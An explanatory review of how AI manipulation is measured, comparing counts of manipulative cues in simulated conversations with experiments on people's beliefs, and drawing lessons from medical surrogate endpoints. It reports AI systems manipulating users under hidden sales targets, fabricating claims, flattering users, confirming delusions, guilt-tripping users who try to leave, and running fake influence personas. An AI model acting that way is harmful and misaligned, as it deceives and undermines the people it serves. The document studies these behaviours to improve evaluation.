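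Seven points is modest, but both users were models and may share the same faults. Evidence on how simulated users compare with people comes mostly from other kinds of test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes experiments in which Seshadri and colleagues tested customer-service agents with people in four countries and with simulated customers. The agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on the simulator. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Polite users who ask more questions might give a manipulative assistant more openings, which could be one reason Gemini used far more cues with simulated users than with people in Google DeepMind's study.

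ChatbotManip is further from real use, because a single model wrote both sides of each conversation. The conversations are good material for training people or software to recognise manipulative tactics, but weak evidence of how those models behave with real users.

Conversation length has a less predictable effect. In ten-round conversations, Kowal and colleagues saw attempts to persuade become rarer as the discussion drifted, so they settled on three rounds. Yue and colleagues found that emotional blackmail and attempts to make users dependent appeared mainly in the later of their four rounds. A one-reply test would overstate how common attempts to persuade are and understate the other two behaviours.

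### Judges and rates

Kran and colleagues had three models judge the same 9,240 replies for dark patterns. The average rate was 32% according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% according to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48% according to GPT-4o, which became the headline figure. If models failed when their rate was above 40%, 4 of the 14 would have failed based on Claude's labels and 10 based on GPT-4o's.

Yet the judges put the models in almost the same order. The rank correlation between Claude's and GPT-4o's average scores, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.99. For this test, the choice of judge hardly affects a comparison between models, but it can decide whether a model meets a fixed limit. However, the Gemini judge seemed lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias, which complicates comparisons on that measure.

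A count of yes-or-no labels treats a hint and a threat alike. Kowal and colleagues tested whether the judge could rate the degree of persuasion instead. They told a model how strongly to persuade and asked the judge to recover the instructed strength from the text. With GPT-4o as persuader, the judge was right 86% of the time when it only had to tell an attempt from no attempt. On a 100-point scale it was right 2% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed, and it chose certain numbers, such as 85, repeatedly. Some of the errors may have come from the persuader, since few human writers could produce 100 distinguishable strengths of argument either. After this test, Kowal and colleagues returned to yes-or-no labels.

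The last choice is what to divide by, such as the number of replies or the number of conversations. If a system manipulates in 10% of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, then about 65% of its ten-reply conversations (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will contain at least one manipulative reply. The 84% in ChatbotManip is a share of whole conversations, so it cannot be compared directly with the 30.3% of replies that Google DeepMind found manipulative under explicit steering.

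### CogManip and its correlation of −0.89

Yue and colleagues published the most ambitious of these tests in June 2026. Their 15 strategies fall into three groups:

- **Information:** for example, fabricating facts, claiming false authority, or blaming the user's sensitivity for an outside problem.
- **Emotion:** flattery, false urgency, encouraging dependence and emotional blackmail, among others.
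- **Strategy:** for example, making a small concession as bait, or hiding a preference behind a show of neutrality.

The 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic issues and decisions near a legal or moral boundary. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of them from hand-made examples, and the researchers removed the poor ones. GPT-4o played the user in every conversation, and a version of GPT-4o also acted as judge.

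The tested model's instructions included a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), a list of the user's vulnerabilities, and a requirement to write out a private strategy before each reply. The scores therefore measure how models behave when they have a motive to manipulate and know the user's weak points.

The judge gave each strategy 0 to 10 points and added them up. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, and each differed significantly from each of the other nine models. These four are among the five most capable models in the test by a public ranking. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower, which Yue and colleagues attribute to its safety training. That may be right, but the judge came from the same developer and may also have scored it more leniently.

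Two strategies, denying facts and refusing to admit an error, never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages them. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user rarely gave the models a chance to use them, since an assistant can refuse to admit an error only after someone has pointed one out.

The judge also gave each conversation a Manipulation Resistance Index, from 0 (the user capitulated) to 1 (the user stayed fully independent). The correlation between the total manipulation score and this index was about −0.89. Taken at face value, the models that manipulate most also sway users most, so a single score could stand for both. In Google DeepMind's experiments with people, however, a more than threefold increase in replies with cues had no clear extra effect on policy beliefs.

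The design of the test explains much of the difference. The simulated user had instructions to be critical, but also to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI exploited one of its weaknesses. The script therefore linked exploiting a weakness to progress in persuading the user. Real people follow no such script, and some become suspicious when an assistant tries this.

The judge then scored manipulation and resistance in a single pass over the same conversation. Its manipulation scale already refers to the effect on the user, since a score of 4 to 6 requires some influence on the user's thinking or emotions, and 9 or 10 requires that the user has lost all autonomy. A conversation in which the user gives in therefore earns more manipulation points by definition. The judge could also read the tested model's private strategy, and was told to look for even an extra sentence of empathy and not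 to "give 0 lightly". It recorded the manipulation scores before the resistance score. A person who has just awarded 60 points for manipulation is likely to rate the user's resistance as weaker, and a language model may well do the same.

Averaging makes the relationship look even stronger. The −0.89 comes from 65 points, one for each model in each kind of scenario, and each point averages 200 conversations. Suppose only a tenth of the variation in each measure lies between these 65 groups, the groups' true averages correlate at −0.93, and the rest of the variation is unrelated noise. Averaging 200 conversations removes nearly all the noise, so the 65 points would correlate at about −0.93 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/200), or −0.89. Single conversations would correlate at only −0.93 × 0.1, or about −0.09. The published figure is therefore compatible with a score that barely predicts whether a particular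 user gave in, but also with a much stronger link, and we cannot tell which from the averages.

The averages also hide differences between strategies. Emotional blackmail had a correlation of −0.81 with resistance and encouraging dependence had one of −0.73, while "tactical deception", one of the most common strategies, had no significant correlation. The show of neutrality, also common, correlated with *more* resistance (0.34). Faked authority and fabrication were rare, but each extra point of either was associated with a drop of more than 0.1 in the resistance index, about three times the drop for a point of flattery. Adding the 15 scores together gives all these points equal weight.

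Human raters provide a partial check. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two raters for each. Their scoring habits differed so much that the researchers had to put every rater's scores on a common scale before comparing them with the judge's. The correlation was then 0.459, which is not a fluke in a sample of this size. Yue and colleagues regard it as strong support for the judge, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones (0.459² ≈ 0.21). The comparison covers the manipulation scores but not the resistance index.

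An extra experiment gives another reason for caution. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for dependence and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its score for hiding a preference behind neutrality rose. The model may really have been hiding a preference, but a judge told to expect covert manipulation could easily mistake real neutrality for a pretence of it.

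CogManip is useful for comparing models under the same pressure, and its scenarios are much richer than single prompts. A better test of the −0.89 correlation would use human participants, have separate judges assign the two scores without seeing each other's work, and report the correlation for individual conversations.

### What a count leaves out

A process measure can detect only the tactics its designers thought to look for. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, including many unrelated to manipulation, and found that 81% tested only for risks defined in advance. This limitation matters more for manipulation than for a risk like toxic language, because a model can influence someone in many ways, and one trained against a published list of tactics could learn to use tactics that aren't on it.

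The selective use of true facts is especially hard to count, and most judges would find nothing to flag in what the calm supplement seller says. Yue and colleagues do include filtering out alternatives under one of their strategies, and reading the model's private plan might reveal the omission. It would be more dependable to give the assistant a file of every relevant trial, favourable or not, and check which ones it mentions to the user. Somebody would have to assemble that evidence for every scenario, which may be why these tests do not do it.

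Counting manipulative replies misses slow influence almost entirely. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 68% of benchmarks relied on isolated single turns. The longest conversations in the four tests here last around ten turns, whereas a companion app may talk to the same person every evening for a year. That person could gradually stop consulting anyone else without the app ever giving a reply that a rater would mark as manipulative.

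Rates also don't show how serious each case is. An assistant that exaggerates a product's popularity in 20% of conversations would have a higher rate than one that frightens a diabetic user out of taking insulin in 1%, even though the second could do far more harm. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity. CogManip's 0-to-10 scores do not solve this, because they measure how hard the assistant pushes and not what the user could lose. The insulin warning could score low if it were a single quiet sentence.

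### What a count does well

Counting manipulative behaviour takes much less time and effort than measuring its effects on people. Kowal and colleagues could run their full test on a commercial model in about ten minutes, while Google DeepMind needed more than 10,000 participants to measure the effects of one model. A developer can therefore test every version before release, and can change one sentence of the instructions to see what difference it makes.

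Repeating the test also shows when a model gets worse. The rates alone showed that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on extreme topics, and the near-zero results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made it hard to argue that the problem could not be fixed. But researchers have to repeat the test promptly. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate varied widely between successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, some of which are no longer available to test.

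Some manipulative behaviour can hardly be studied without simulated users. No ethics board would let researchers measure how many volunteers a chatbot can talk into joining a terrorist group. Tests with simulated users cannot measure this either, but they can show whether the chatbot will try, which is the relevant fact for process harm.

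## Measuring what happens to people: belief, behaviour and harm

Researchers have to test manipulation on people to find out whether it works, usually in a randomised persuasion experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is one of the largest, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Such experiments can measure a change of opinion quite precisely, but a change of opinion is not in itself a harm and may not lead to one.

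### How a persuasion experiment works

1. Participants rate how far they agree with statements about a political issue, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. People in the treatment group discuss the issue with an AI that has instructions to win them over to a particular position. People in the control group have no such conversation.
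4. Everyone rates the statements again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's.

The control group matters because people often answer a little differently the second time, whatever happened in between. Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 62 in the treatment group and from 50 to 53 in the control group. The conversation then accounts for 9 of the 12 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

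Comparing the assigned groups works only if people stay until the end. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and some groups may have lost more people than others. If the people who left were the ones the AI had annoyed, the AI would look more persuasive than it was. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

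A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably larger models. These figures are averages, and an average of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10 or, much more worryingly, that one person in eight moved by 80 and the rest didn't move at all.

### The choice of baseline

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI instead of talking to one. Talking to GPT-4.5 moved opinion 10.5 points more than no persuasion did, but only 3.6 points more than reading its written message. The larger figure applies to someone who would otherwise have heard no argument, and the smaller one to someone who would otherwise have read a leaflet.

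If researchers test every model against the same baseline, a weak baseline makes all the models look more effective but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when the baseline varies from test to test, as in Google DeepMind's experiments, where each topic had its own information cards. The table shows how many people strengthened their belief after talking to Gemini under explicit steering and how many did so after reading the cards.

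| Subject | After talking to Gemini | After reading the cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 333 of 567 (59%) | 315 of 546 (58%) | 1.04 |
| Public policy | 371 of 660 (56%) | 312 of 666 (47%) | 1.46 |
| Finance | 316 of 644 (49%) | 99 of 588 (17%) | 4.76 |

By percentages, Gemini was most effective in health, then policy, then finance, but the odds ratios reverse that order. With the same data, a company might direct its safety work at health if it looked at the percentages, or at finance if it looked at the odds ratios.

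Chance could explain part of this reversal, since the percentages for health and policy are less than three points apart, but it is unlikely to explain why finance moved from last place to first. When Akbulut and colleagues compared the card groups, the odds of strengthening a belief were 0.15 times as high with the finance cards as with the health cards (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.20). Among people who began on the opposite side from the AI, finance came first by either method, and only health and policy changed places.

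Neither ranking measures Gemini's effect against reading nothing. The percentages include people who would have become more convinced anyway, and the odds ratios depend on how persuasive the cards were. A group that read nothing would provide the missing baseline. If 10% of that group had strengthened their beliefs on each subject, the odds ratios against it would be 12.8 for health, 11.6 for policy and 8.7 for finance, the same order as the percentages. But the true share probably differs between subjects, and nobody measured it.

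The best baseline depends on the decision, so a single published effect size cannot inform decisions that need different baselines. A clinic considering replacing its leaflets with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with the leaflets. A regulator who wants to know how much damage an assistant's hidden sales target does should compare that assistant with an honest one, as Sabour and colleagues did.

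### Persuasion without manipulation

An honest expert and a con artist might both move someone's opinion by ten points. To learn how the models were persuading people, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values), did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

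The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions. This is only an association, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims directly. Still, it suggests that much of the persuasion an efficacy score measures comes from people responding to what look like good reasons.

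Many of those reasons were false. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to a language model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate less often, by about 12.5 percentage points.

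Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, whereas the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the more persuasive AI would therefore hear about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and about 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9. A researcher could not tell from the size of the opinion change which kind of claim had caused it.

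The false claims may have done little to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy could be a by-product of making so many claims. Even so, people heard the false claims and may have believed them.

Checking each claim has the same blind spot as counting tactics: the calm supplement seller would score 100% for accuracy.

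Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, show more directly that a shift in belief can go either way. They had AI argue for conspiracy theories with some people and against them with others, and found that people were not inherently harder to mislead than to inform. The two kinds of AI differed more in their effect on behaviour. When participants later wrote mock social media posts, debunking improved the posts considerably, while promoting a conspiracy had little effect. A study that measured only beliefs would have missed this difference, but the posts alone would have made the misleading AI look nearly harmless.

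To separate informing from misleading, researchers can give people the missing facts afterwards and measure their beliefs again. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of the AI that had promoted conspiracies. If someone drops a belief after learning the missing facts, the belief probably depended on not knowing them. A belief that survives is more likely to rest on good reasons, although people may also hold on to one out of pride. Researchers could also test what people know. In the supplement experiments, they could have asked participants to name the side effects of both products. An assistant that changed people's preferences and also raised their test scores would be harder to accuse of manipulation.

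### Satisfaction as a measure of harm

Even when researchers know that an AI has misled someone, they still need a standard for deciding whether that person is worse off. Asking the person may be unreliable, because manipulation can change the preferences they use to answer.

Imagine a woman who rates an evening with friends at 8 out of 10 and an evening with a companion app at 4. The app spends a year flattering her and criticising her friends. She now rates evenings with friends at 3 and evenings with the app at 7, and she spends every evening with the app. A customer survey would count her as satisfied. Her evenings are 4 points better than evenings with friends by her present ratings, but 4 points worse by her earlier ones.

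Her earlier ratings are not automatically the right ones to use, since people's preferences also change for good reasons. Someone who learns to enjoy exercise is not worse off just because they used to hate it. Researchers could use her old preferences, her new ones, or the ones she would have if she knew what the app had been doing, but they cannot settle that choice by collecting more data.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that doesn't rely on user satisfaction: a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They applied it to 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from about a week in December 2025. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential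 to disempower the user, from none to severe.

Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality.

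In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Claude most commonly distorted reality by agreeing with what users already believed, often after they asked for confirmation. Much of this is probably not manipulation, because Claude was not trying to steer anyone towards a goal. It may still be harmful, but an experiment that measures whether people move towards the AI's goal would not detect it.

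Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs but well below average where they had acted against their values.

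This is probably because people can complain only about harm they have noticed. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Most who had come to believe in a conspiracy kept believing it, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. However, the low approval for regretted actions is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify these cases.

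These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings, and more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The approval ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more careful reply.

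*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* gives experimental evidence that complaints can be a poor guide to influence. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read an exchange ending with one of these replies (the neutral one was worded slightly differently) and rated their intention to stop using such an app.

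| Companion's reply | Average extra time | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Protests that it hasn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest, yet they were no more likely to want to quit the app or criticise it to others than people who received a neutral goodbye. Expected enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another 1,160 people, the promise raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but had no significant effect on expected enjoyment.

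Across the five manipulative replies, the rank correlation between extra time and intention to quit is −0.3. Five replies are too few to establish a relationship, but a company that monitored only cancellations and complaints would have no reason to remove the reply that kept people chatting longest. An extra minute or so of chatting does little harm, if any, but the same tactic could matter more to someone who tries to log off every night and fails.

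### Rare and delayed harm

Researchers cannot deliberately cause the harms that matter most. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm would be indefensible, so their participants risked only small bonuses. Someone might still be seriously harmed by accident in a large experiment, but the absence of such harm does not necessarily mean the AI is safe.

Suppose each person has the same independent probability p of serious harm. The chance that none of n people is seriously harmed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no serious harm is observed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

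In Google DeepMind's experiments, 6,812 people talked to Gemini. If the researchers had looked for serious harm among them and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as 3/6,812, or about 1 in 2,270. Among a billion users, that would be about 440,000 people. The study did not measure serious harm, so this calculation illustrates statistical power and does not estimate the harm Gemini does. It also assumes each user has one short conversation, when many people have hundreds. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million participants.

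The rates from real conversations suggest that the problem is practical. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. At that rate, a sample of 6,812 conversations would contain 1.2 such cases on average, and about 29% of samples that size would contain none.

Harm that also happens without AI is even harder to measure. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 lose their savings in a bad investment each year, and an AI adviser raises this to 15. A trial would need to follow about 78,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

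Most persuasion experiments end within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an immediate measurement would greatly overstate the lasting change in opinion. But even a belief that fades within a month can cause permanent harm if the person has already acted on it, for example by voting or transferring their pension.

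Other harms may grow over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those distortions. For example, they may lose the friends who might have corrected them. The researchers could not test this because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

Records of real use can reveal rare and slow harms that trials would miss, but they have no control group. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have changed people's behaviour, but different people may also have started using Claude or rating their conversations, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

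### Effects on groups and societies

A standard trial assumes that what happens to one participant does not affect another, but in ordinary life people talk to each other. Suppose an assistant moves its users' opinions by 4 points, and those users then move their friends in the control group by 1 point. The measured effect will be 3 points, even though the assistant has moved both groups.

Some effects appear only across a population. If millions of people ask the same assistant about a tax reform, it might give all of them accurate arguments for the same side. Each person could end up better informed, while the country loses some of the disagreement that helps people notice mistakes. An experiment on individuals would record successful rational persuasion and miss that loss.

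Small effects can also matter when they reach enough people. A shift of half a percentage point can decide a close election, but Google DeepMind's policy experiments were far too small to detect an effect of that size.

Research on society-wide effects has produced more predictions than measurements. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on how generative AI might harm the information people rely on. More than a third expressed fears about democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics.

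Lai and colleagues recommend starting with specific changes in settings that keep good records. It would be hard to measure whether AI is eroding democracy, but researchers could ask people who had planned to vote whether false information sent them to the wrong polling place. Even narrow questions can need several baselines. To find out whether fake AI-written papers are reducing trust in science, researchers would need to know how many unreliable papers journals rejected or retracted before generative AI, and how much people trusted science then. Journals don't usually publish their rejections, so part of that baseline may be impossible to recover.

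A simpler approach is to measure how far a campaign spreads. Ben Nimmo's 2020 Breakout Scale ranks covert influence campaigns by how many platforms they reach, whether mainstream media pick them up, and whether they lead to a policy response or a call to violence. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that this works for campaigns that try to go viral but not for those that build relationships. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run fake social media personas that promoted political views for paying clients. A persona that spends a year winning the trust of forty people in a local group would rank near the bottom of a scale based on reach, even if all forty then voted as its client wanted.

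## Choosing between process and outcome measures: lessons from medicine and industrial safety

Health researchers debated process and outcome measures decades before anyone tested a chatbot for manipulation. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005, reprinted from 1966) describes three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications and management. Process is the care itself, including whether a doctor ordered the right tests and operated competently. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, lasting disability or death.

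For an AI assistant, structure would include whether its operator has given it a sales target and whether anyone reviews its conversations. These facts are easy to check but may reveal little about how the assistant behaves. Donabedian found the same weakness in New York City hospitals, where accreditation by itself did not appear related to the quality of care.

Few people dispute that outcomes matter. But outcomes depend on much besides medical care, they can take decades to appear, and a high death rate does not show which part of the care went wrong. People can also disagree about what a good outcome is. For example, Donabedian mentions a standard treatment that fixed a dislocated hip in one position, which could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

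Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care but thought that the process of care could be more relevant for judging whether a doctor practises well. A patient may die despite excellent treatment or survive poor treatment. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine, however, concluded in 1974, "Quality should be measured by results" (quoted in McAuliffe, 1979, *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*).

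### Why treatment records reveal differences sooner than deaths

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how much data process and outcome measures each need. They imagined two English hospitals that each admit 450 heart attack patients a year. The hospitals have identical patients and differ only in how often they use four treatments that randomised trials had shown to save lives: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. They estimated that 30% of patients would die if none received these treatments, and 14% would die if everyone who could benefit received them.

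Hospital A uses none of the treatments. The table shows how long an inspector would need to collect data to have an 80% chance of detecting that hospital B is better. The middle column follows from their assumption that deaths fall in proportion to use of the treatments.

| Death rate in hospital B | Use of the treatments in B | Data needed on deaths | Data needed on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
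| 21% | 56% | 1 year | Under 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
| 25% | 31% | 3 years (1,350 patients per hospital) | 27 patients per hospital |
| 29% | 6% | 73 years | 4 months |

Treatment records are more sensitive than death rates because most treated patients would have had the same outcome anyway. Full treatment saves about 16 patients in 100, so raising its use by 31 percentage points lowers the death rate by only 5 points. The difference in treatment is about six times as large as the difference in deaths. The number of patients needed rises roughly with the square of that ratio, so comparing deaths takes nearly 40 times as many patients. This explains most of the gap between the 27 patients needed with treatment records and the 1,350 needed with death rates.

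Process measures also show what to fix. If a hospital rarely gives aspirin, its managers know what to change, whereas a high death rate only gives them a reason to look for a problem.

These advantages depend on knowing that the process causes the outcome. For example, an early analysis of several trials suggested that intravenous magnesium helped heart-attack patients, but large later trials did not support this. Inspectors who had graded hospitals on their use of magnesium would have measured that use precisely but learned little about the quality of care.

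Mant and Hicks also admit that their comparison leaves out hard-to-record factors, such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. If such factors matter a lot, death rates are relatively more useful because they reflect everything the hospital does. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) similarly says that process measures are more sensitive but outcomes are of greater intrinsic interest.

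Trials showed that aspirin saves lives before anyone proposed grading hospitals on whether they gave it. There is no comparable evidence that removing manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, from a chatbot's replies protects its users.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

After a heart attack, some people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. Regulators approved the drugs for people with severe or life-threatening symptoms before any trial had tested whether they prevented deaths, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

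The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial describes how 2,309 patients first tried drugs meant to suppress irregular heartbeats. A drug suppressed them in 1,727 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so the treatment had appeared to work for everyone in the comparison.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 people taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 people on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

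The heartbeat had served as a surrogate, an easily observed measure used in place of the outcome that matters. It did predict who was in danger, but changing it with these drugs did not remove the danger. Fleming and DeMets argue that correlating with an outcome does not make a measure a valid surrogate for it.

Other surrogates have failed in the same way. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. The treatment increased spinal bone density by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

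A surrogate such as cholesterol can also be reliable for one treatment but not for another. Fleming and DeMets discuss an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose slightly. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

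### Prentice's condition

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), published the same year as the preliminary heart-drug results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. A measure qualifies only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice's main condition, in a simplified form, is:

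P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must give us no further information about the outcome. Two patients with equally steady heartbeats must face the same risk of death, even if one takes the drug and the other takes a placebo. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T).

When the surrogate is a yes-or-no measure and Prentice's condition holds, the treatment's effect on the outcome equals its effect on the surrogate multiplied by the difference in outcome between people with and without the surrogate. Suppose 40% of users buy a supplement after a conversation with a manipulative cue, compared with 30% after one without, and an instruction to manipulate raises the share of conversations with a cue from 20% to 70%. If the condition holds, the purchase rate should rise by 10 points × 0.5, or 5 points. If it rises by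 12 points instead, the instruction must also affect purchases in some way that the cues do not capture, or the two groups must differ in some other respect.

The heart drugs failed this kind of check. Steadier heartbeats were associated with fewer deaths, so a drug that only steadied the heartbeat should have reduced deaths. Deaths rose instead, so the drugs must have harmed patients in some other way.

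*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) gives two assumptions that together guarantee Prentice's condition. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the outcome and either the treatment or the surrogate. Random assignment rules out unmeasured factors that influence both treatment and outcome, but not those that influence both surrogate and outcome. For example, a user's stubbornness might lead an assistant to use more guilt and also make the user less likely to buy.

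*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) uses a version of the condition that deals with part of this problem. It requires that, among people with the same baseline characteristics and the same surrogate value, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. This would help if researchers had measured each user's stubbornness before the conversation, but it would not help with traits they had not measured.

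Even a surrogate that affects the outcome in the expected direction can mislead, a problem that *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls the surrogate paradox. For example, a guilt trip might make 60 of 100 users 10 percentage points more likely to buy and make the other 40, who resent it, less likely by the same amount. Compared with using no guilt trips, using them on everyone would produce two extra sales on average. But if an instruction makes the assistant start using them only on those 40, guilt-tripping increases while sales fall by four on average.

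Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Smoking records might stand in for lung cancer when comparing anti-smoking classes, but they would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent lung cancer, because a pill could work without changing how much people smoke.

### The cue rate as a surrogate for influence

Akbulut and colleagues recognise why developers might want to use manipulative behaviour as a surrogate for effects on people. If it strongly predicted those effects, a developer could observe a model's behaviour before release to estimate the impact it would have after release. The paper's public-policy experiments allow a rough check of this. The instruction to manipulate is the treatment, the manipulative cues are the surrogate, and beliefs or petition signatures are the outcome.

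The last column below gives the sample size needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed, at the usual 5% significance level. The figure for the cue rate is calculated as if replies were independent, so the sample actually needed would be somewhat larger.

| Measure | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Sample needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
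| Replies with a manipulative cue | 8.8% | 30.3% | About 50 replies |
| Strengthened belief | 55.1% | 56.2% | About 32,000 people |
| Signed petition | 38.8% | 40.3% | About 15,000 people |

The cue rate is sensitive, as Mant and Hicks found treatment records to be, but it did not work as a surrogate for effect here. It more than tripled while the two outcomes barely changed.

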